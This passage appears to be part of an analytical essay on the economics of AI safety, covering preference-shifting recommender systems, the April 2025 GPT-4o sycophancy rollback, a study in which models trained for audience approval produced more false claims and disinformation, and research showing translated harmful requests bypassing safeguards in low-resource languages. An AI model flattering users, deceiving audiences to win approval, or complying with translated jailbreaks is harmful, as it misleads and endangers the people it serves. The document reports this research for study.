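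Carroll and colleagues argue that systems that recommend videos or posts and learn from clicks have roughly this objective, because each click records what the person wants at that moment. Scoring everything by the person's initial wishes doesn't solve the problem, because if Bob begins as a believer, the system will work to keep him one. They give the example of a therapy chatbot trained on what a patient wants at the start, which might keep encouraging unhealthy habits of thought that the patient would otherwise have come to question.

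A comparison of eight definitions of what it could mean to serve someone whose wishes change found that each either rewards some influence people wouldn't want or is so cautious that in many situations the system does best to do nothing. Training a system to look only a few steps ahead weakens its incentive to change people, since the benefit comes later, but can create other incentives for influence. Whether influence seems right also depends on how the person changes. Many people would be glad to have a system that led someone to enjoy exercise, even if the numbers in the model were the same as in a case of unwanted influence.

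Their model has one system and no rivals. In the *a* and *b* market with three labs, influence can also remove a choice from users whose own preferences haven't changed. Two labs serve *a* and win 30 percent of users each, while the third serves *b* and wins 40. Suppose that regularly using the first two labs' models, or seeing what friends get from them, leads 7 of every 100 users to switch from wanting *b* to wanting *a*. The third lab now wins 33 percent, slightly less than the one-third of the market it would get by switching to *a*. It switches, and no lab serves the 33 percent of users who still want *b*.

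The first two labs each end up with a third of the market instead of 30 percent, so they gain from the change whether or not they intended it. A survey taken afterwards would show that most people wanted *a*, which would appear to justify what all three labs were doing. To judge whether the labs had served people well, we would need to know what users wanted before the models reached them.

### Where a fixed audience is still a good approximation

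The older models are still useful for short-run questions. Between releases, a lab's model is more or less fixed and most of its users stay. Collina and colleagues assume that providers commit first and users choose afterwards, because training a model takes much longer than trying one out. Treating the audience as fixed causes little error when the question is, for example, whether a lab should cut its price this month.

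For AI, however, the period is short. As the TechCentral.ie figure showed, most of Anthropic's recent revenue came from models only a few months old. Within a year, a lab's customers may have changed models twice, and its developers will have learned from how customers used each one. Large computing contracts last several years, so a forecast of what customers will pay for over that time can't assume that customers will stay the same.

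Business buyers with contracts fit the assumption better than consumers do. A bank wants logs its auditors can check because its regulators require them, and using Claude won't change that. The bank can state its needs before it signs and may have staff who test whether it is getting what it paid for. If its contract also stops the lab from storing its data, the lab learns little from the bank's use, which removes most of the feedback in Ginart and colleagues' simulations. Choosing a price or a safeguard for such buyers is close to choosing a position on Hotelling's line, where buyers' preferences are fixed.

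Even so, buyers can leave when a contract ends, or decline a new product. As described earlier, some businesses turned down Fable 5 because Anthropic insisted on keeping their data. A study of Fable 5's customers at that point would have covered the businesses that minded this rule least, and so would have underestimated how much it cost Anthropic.

A lab may misjudge how much a safeguard is worth if it looks only at what its current users do, because the people who might value the safeguard most could be among those who left or never signed up. To count them, the lab would have to survey people outside its customer base, or offer the safeguard to a random sample for long enough to see who comes back.

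## Who is protected when one model serves many kinds of users

A lab can overlook some of its model's users because it usually judges the model by its average behavior. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer to 1 in 1,000 questions from most users, but to 1 in 20 from a group that sends 2 percent of the questions. The overall rate is about 1 in 500, which may look acceptable, although that small group receives half of the dangerous answers.

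A model's ordinary behaviour can fail people for different reasons. An agreeable tone suits most users but may encourage someone in a mental-health crisis to act on a harmful idea. A model can't see a user's age, so it may talk to a twelve-year-old as if to an adult. Its safety training may have included few examples in languages such as Hausa or Javanese. A hospital or bank that adapts the model for its own work will ask it questions the lab never tested.

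### When it pays to protect a group

Suppose four equal labs share a group of users worth 20 in profit, so each earns 5. Making a model safe for the group costs 12. If the users notice and switch, the first lab to pay wins the whole group. Its profit from them rises by 15, so it comes out 3 ahead. A second lab would win back only half the group, worth 10, so it doesn't pay. The group is still safe, because everyone in it has moved to the first lab.

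If the users can't tell which model is safe, nobody switches and no lab pays, however large the harm.

If only a fraction *f* of the group notices, the first lab gains 15*f*, so it pays for the protection only when *f* is above 80 percent. Competition strengthens the incentive to protect the group. If the whole group noticed, the first lab would gain only 10 with two labs in the market and wouldn't pay, whereas with three it would gain about 13. But all of the gain is business taken from the other labs, so protecting the group leaves the labs together 12 worse off.

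### An update that users liked

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. The updated model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains its models to produce answers that score well on several signals at once, and the update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes that this signal and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had kept flattery in check.

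The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small number of users who tried it before release liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery and relied on the users' reactions. The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. On Sunday OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

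A trial that averages users' reactions can hide serious harm to a few of them. Suppose that 1 percent of users are in crisis and an update cuts their approval from 80 percent to zero, while everyone else's rises from 80 to 82 percent. Average approval still rises to about 81 percent. Some people in crisis may not disapprove of harmful answers. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Bloomberg reported that a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, and got them. This case doesn't show how often ChatGPT gave harmful answers that users had asked for. A lab whose model refused such requests would be offering a safeguard that those users didn't want.

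OpenAI did not mention rivals in its account, so the episode is weak evidence about competition. Willison (2025) quotes an earlier post in which the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* reports that the company also said no single default can suit 500 million users. Competition may have helped end the episode, since ordinary users noticed the flattery and complained. If the model had flattered only people in crisis, OpenAI would have received far fewer complaints.

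OpenAI has since promised to let problems of this kind block a release even when the trial results look good. Until then, the safety tests that could block a release had mostly covered malicious users, though the company also tested answers about suicide and health. It conceded that people's use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice had not been a primary focus.

### Training a model to win an audience

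OpenAI's update was an accident with one model, while *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) deliberately tested what happens when developers train models to win approval. El and Zou had two small open models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, write sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts. Twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o mini, compared two versions of each message and said which they preferred and why. El and Zou then trained the models in two ways, either on the winning messages alone or on the audience's comments as well. GPT-4o checked messages about new products, candidates and news stories for harmful content.

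Here are the percentages of harmful messages before and after training that included the comments:

| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claims about a product | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Populist rhetoric in a campaign | 26.7 | 29.9 | 23.0 | 25.0 |
| Disinformation in a campaign | 5.7 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.7 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 5.5 |
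| Encouraging unsafe behaviour on social media | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

Harm rose in nine of the ten cases. The paper's most striking figure, a 188.6 percent increase in disinformation, is a rise from 1.7 to 4.8 percent of Qwen's posts. Some of its other headline comparisons are misleading. The abstract pairs a 6.3 percent gain in sales with a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but the two results come from different training methods. When El and Zou trained Qwen only on winning sales pitches, its false claims rose from 0.9 to 1.4 percent of pitches, but its win rate barely rose.

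The method also left minority preferences out of the training signal. The version that most of the twenty people preferred counted as the winner, so a vote of 11 to 9 had the same effect as a unanimous one. Training on everyone's comments, including those of people who had preferred the losing version, did about as much harm on average.

Separately, human readers preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons, which suggests that the gains in persuasion carry over to people, at least modestly. The comparisons don't show whether a misled customer would come back. The simulated audience never received the product, so it could not punish a seller for lying about it.

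### Safety in less-used languages

In 2023, Yong, Menghini and Bach translated dangerous English requests into languages with little training text. The translated requests got past a leading model's safeguards 79 percent of the time, compared with under 1 percent in English, according to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026). *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a literature review, identifies the model as GPT-4 and describes several later studies in which models were also less safe in languages with less training data.

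*ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) repeated an older test of this kind on 13 models released in 2025 and 2026, using 81,900 pairs of prompts and answers in ten languages. It compared the rate of unsafe answers in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese with the rate in English, Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese. It reports a gap within 1 percentage point for all frontier models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, although its own list shows 2.8 points for Gemini 3 Pro. The gap was larger for small models that anyone can download, at 9.4 points for EXAONE 3.5 7.8B and 17.4 for Llama 3.1 8B.

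A smaller experiment in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) also found a gap between languages. Llama 3.1 8B gave no unsafe answers to 75 English prompts but gave 35 unsafe answers to 375 prompts in five other languages, or 9.3 percent. The comparison used only prompts that the model could attempt in all six languages, because a model whose Swahili was too poor to help a criminal would otherwise have looked safe. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) warns more generally that tests of free-form answers can mistake poor grammar for poor safety. The Llama experiment used one program to translate the prompts and another to judge the answers, with no check on the judge's mistakes.

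Bengali, Swahili and Javanese also have tens of millions of speakers or more. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) found that in most cases, harmful prompts in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili produced less than a tenth of the internal signal that accompanies a refusal in English. A weak signal suggests a risk but doesn't prove that the model will answer. *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested 12 South Asian languages with more than 1.2 billion speakers in total and found that the safety verdict on the same prompt agreed across languages only 12.8 percent of the time. Disagreement is easier to find among twelve languages than between two, but the mistakes went in both directions, with some models refusing harmless requests and others failing to flag dangerous answers.

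The large labs may have closed much of the gap partly as a by-product of capability research. Training on more languages makes a model more useful to people who speak them, and they can tell whether it writes their language well even if they can't judge its safeguards. Developers of free, downloadable models earn nothing directly when another Javanese speaker starts using one, so they have less reason to train on more languages.

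### The same advice for different people

Advice to exercise harder may be good for most people but dangerous for someone with a heart condition. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) tested how much a user's circumstances change the safety of an answer. The researchers asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro questions about health and money modelled on Reddit posts. Healthcare and finance professionals wrote profiles of imaginary clients with low, medium and high vulnerability, based on factors such as debt, isolation and chronic illness. OpenAI's o3 then rated each answer from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), once without the user's profile and once with it.

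Without the profile, the answers scored about 5 (safe). With it, the same answers scored 5 to 6 for the least vulnerable clients and about 3 (somewhat unsafe) for the most vulnerable. For moderately vulnerable clients, the score for health advice fell by about a point and the score for financial advice barely changed.

The researchers tested whether users could close this gap by describing their situation. They added one, three or five facts about the client to each question, choosing either the facts professionals thought most relevant or the facts people said they would be most likely to mention. Neither kind of fact fully closed the gap.

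The ratings came from a model, and Kempermann and colleagues did not check them systematically against human experts. They call the study exploratory and trust the direction of the effect more than its size. Nobody in the study acted on the advice, and the study did not test minors or people in crisis as separate groups. Still, a lab that tests answers without user profiles would probably miss the problem, and so would a user who cannot tell what a safer answer would have been.

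### The firms that adapt a model

A patient or bank customer often encounters a lab's model through another company's product. *Fine-Tuning Games* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2023) models the relationship between a lab and an adapter, a firm that specialises the lab's model for one field. The two agree on how to split the revenue, and the lab improves the model up to some level. The adapter then improves it further, free-rides by selling it as it is, or stays out.

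In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), they add a regulator that sets a minimum level of safety for either firm or both. Suppose that revenue equals the product's final safety level and the firms split it evenly, and that raising safety by some amount costs each firm the square of that amount. Each then stops after adding 0.25, because the next bit of safety would cost it more than the half of the revenue it keeps. The paper's formulas give these results:

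| Minimum safety level | Lab reaches | Final safety | Lab's profit | Adapter's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49 for the adapter | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.38 for the adapter | 0 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| 0.5 for the lab, 1 for the adapter | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

A minimum safety level of 0.49 for the adapter makes the product less safe, even though it is slightly below what the firms would choose anyway. The lab can stop investing because the adapter must now reach 0.49 by itself or leave the market, and the adapter still makes a tiny profit by staying. If the firms split revenue evenly, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety, and the lowest of these lowers it most. In the paper, the firms also bargain over the split. With the 0.49 minimum, the lab then takes 88 percent of the revenue and does half the work, but final safety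 is still 0.49.

Requiring a minimum level of safety from both firms doubles safety and raises each firm's profit by a third. A promise alone wouldn't achieve this, because once the lab had reached 0.5, the adapter would earn more by stopping at 0.75. Laufer and colleagues, like Bueno de Mesquita, see this as one reason some companies ask for regulation.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) finds no such backfiring. In its model, one lab serves several competing firms that adapt its AI and pay for any accidents. These firms therefore add their own safety data to the lab's until they reach the level they want. A required minimum below that level changes nothing, and a higher one makes the model safer, unless it is so strict that firms give up using AI. Competition leads the firms to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's combined profit, because a firm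 with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes customers from the others.

However, the lab may do too little safety work, because every adapter benefits from it and the lab gets only part of that benefit back in fees. Suppose the lab charges a flat subscription, captures half of each adapter's gain, and has to collect four times as much safety data to be twice as useful to them. As long as the adapters also do some safety training themselves, Tsoy's formulas imply that the lab collects a quarter of the data that would be best for the industry as a whole. It collects even less if it charges by usage.

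A regulator choosing between the two models would need to know whether labs can profit by leaving safety to adapters. This seems more likely when a lab has already secured its share of the revenue, as in Laufer and colleagues' model, than when it negotiates fees after doing its safety work, as in Tsoy's. Both models assume that poor safety costs the firms money. Neither covers harm that no customer notices, and Tsoy's also excludes catastrophic risks.

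The law could make such harm expensive. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that whoever bears a loss has a reason to prevent it, so exempting a party that could reduce the harm weakens its reason to do so. Product-liability law is hard to apply to the model's provider. A contract between lab and adapter can settle who pays whom, but it doesn't compensate an injured patient. Meanwhile, the employee who approves the AI's last step may be liable for an error in software somebody else designed.

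If each of the four labs in the example had to pay for the harm its own model did to the group, a lab would spend the 12 when its quarter of the harm exceeded 12, which means the total harm exceeded 48. This works even if users cannot tell the models apart, provided that victims or regulators can trace the harm to a particular lab.

### What general safeguards can do

Labs have good reasons to prefer one set of safeguards for everybody. Suppose there are five groups like the one in the example, each costing 12 to protect separately, and only three would notice. The first lab would spend 36 on those three and ignore the others. If a general safeguard for all five costs 33, choosing it saves the lab 3 and also protects people in the other two groups who already use its model.

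The language results suggest that this happens in practice. *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2026) reports that a single method, Soteria, greatly reduced unsafe answers in languages with many, some and few resources, and worked on several models. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* notes that one filter for harmful text, Qwen3Guard, covers 119 languages, but that such filters rely heavily on machine translations of English examples, which may miss dangers specific to a place. A shared model is also quicker to repair. OpenAI could correct the flattering GPT-4o for everyone with one rollback, although sharing the model had also spread the mistake to everyone a few days earlier.

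Separate models for different kinds of users would need separate tests and updates, and the lab would have to work out who belongs in each group. Suppose 1 percent of users are in crisis, and a detector catches 90 percent of them but wrongly flags 5 percent of everyone else. Of 10,000 users, it would send 90 people in crisis and 495 others to the model for people in crisis, so about 85 percent of that model's users would not need it. Some of them would find it overcautious and leave. A better detector would probably need more information about people's health, age and finances, which many users would rather not share.

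A lab can avoid some of these costs by keeping one model and varying only the safeguards, as Anthropic does with Fable and Mythos. This works for professionals, who will prove who they are to get fewer restrictions. It is harder with teenagers, who have a reason to hide their age if revealing it would bring more restrictions.
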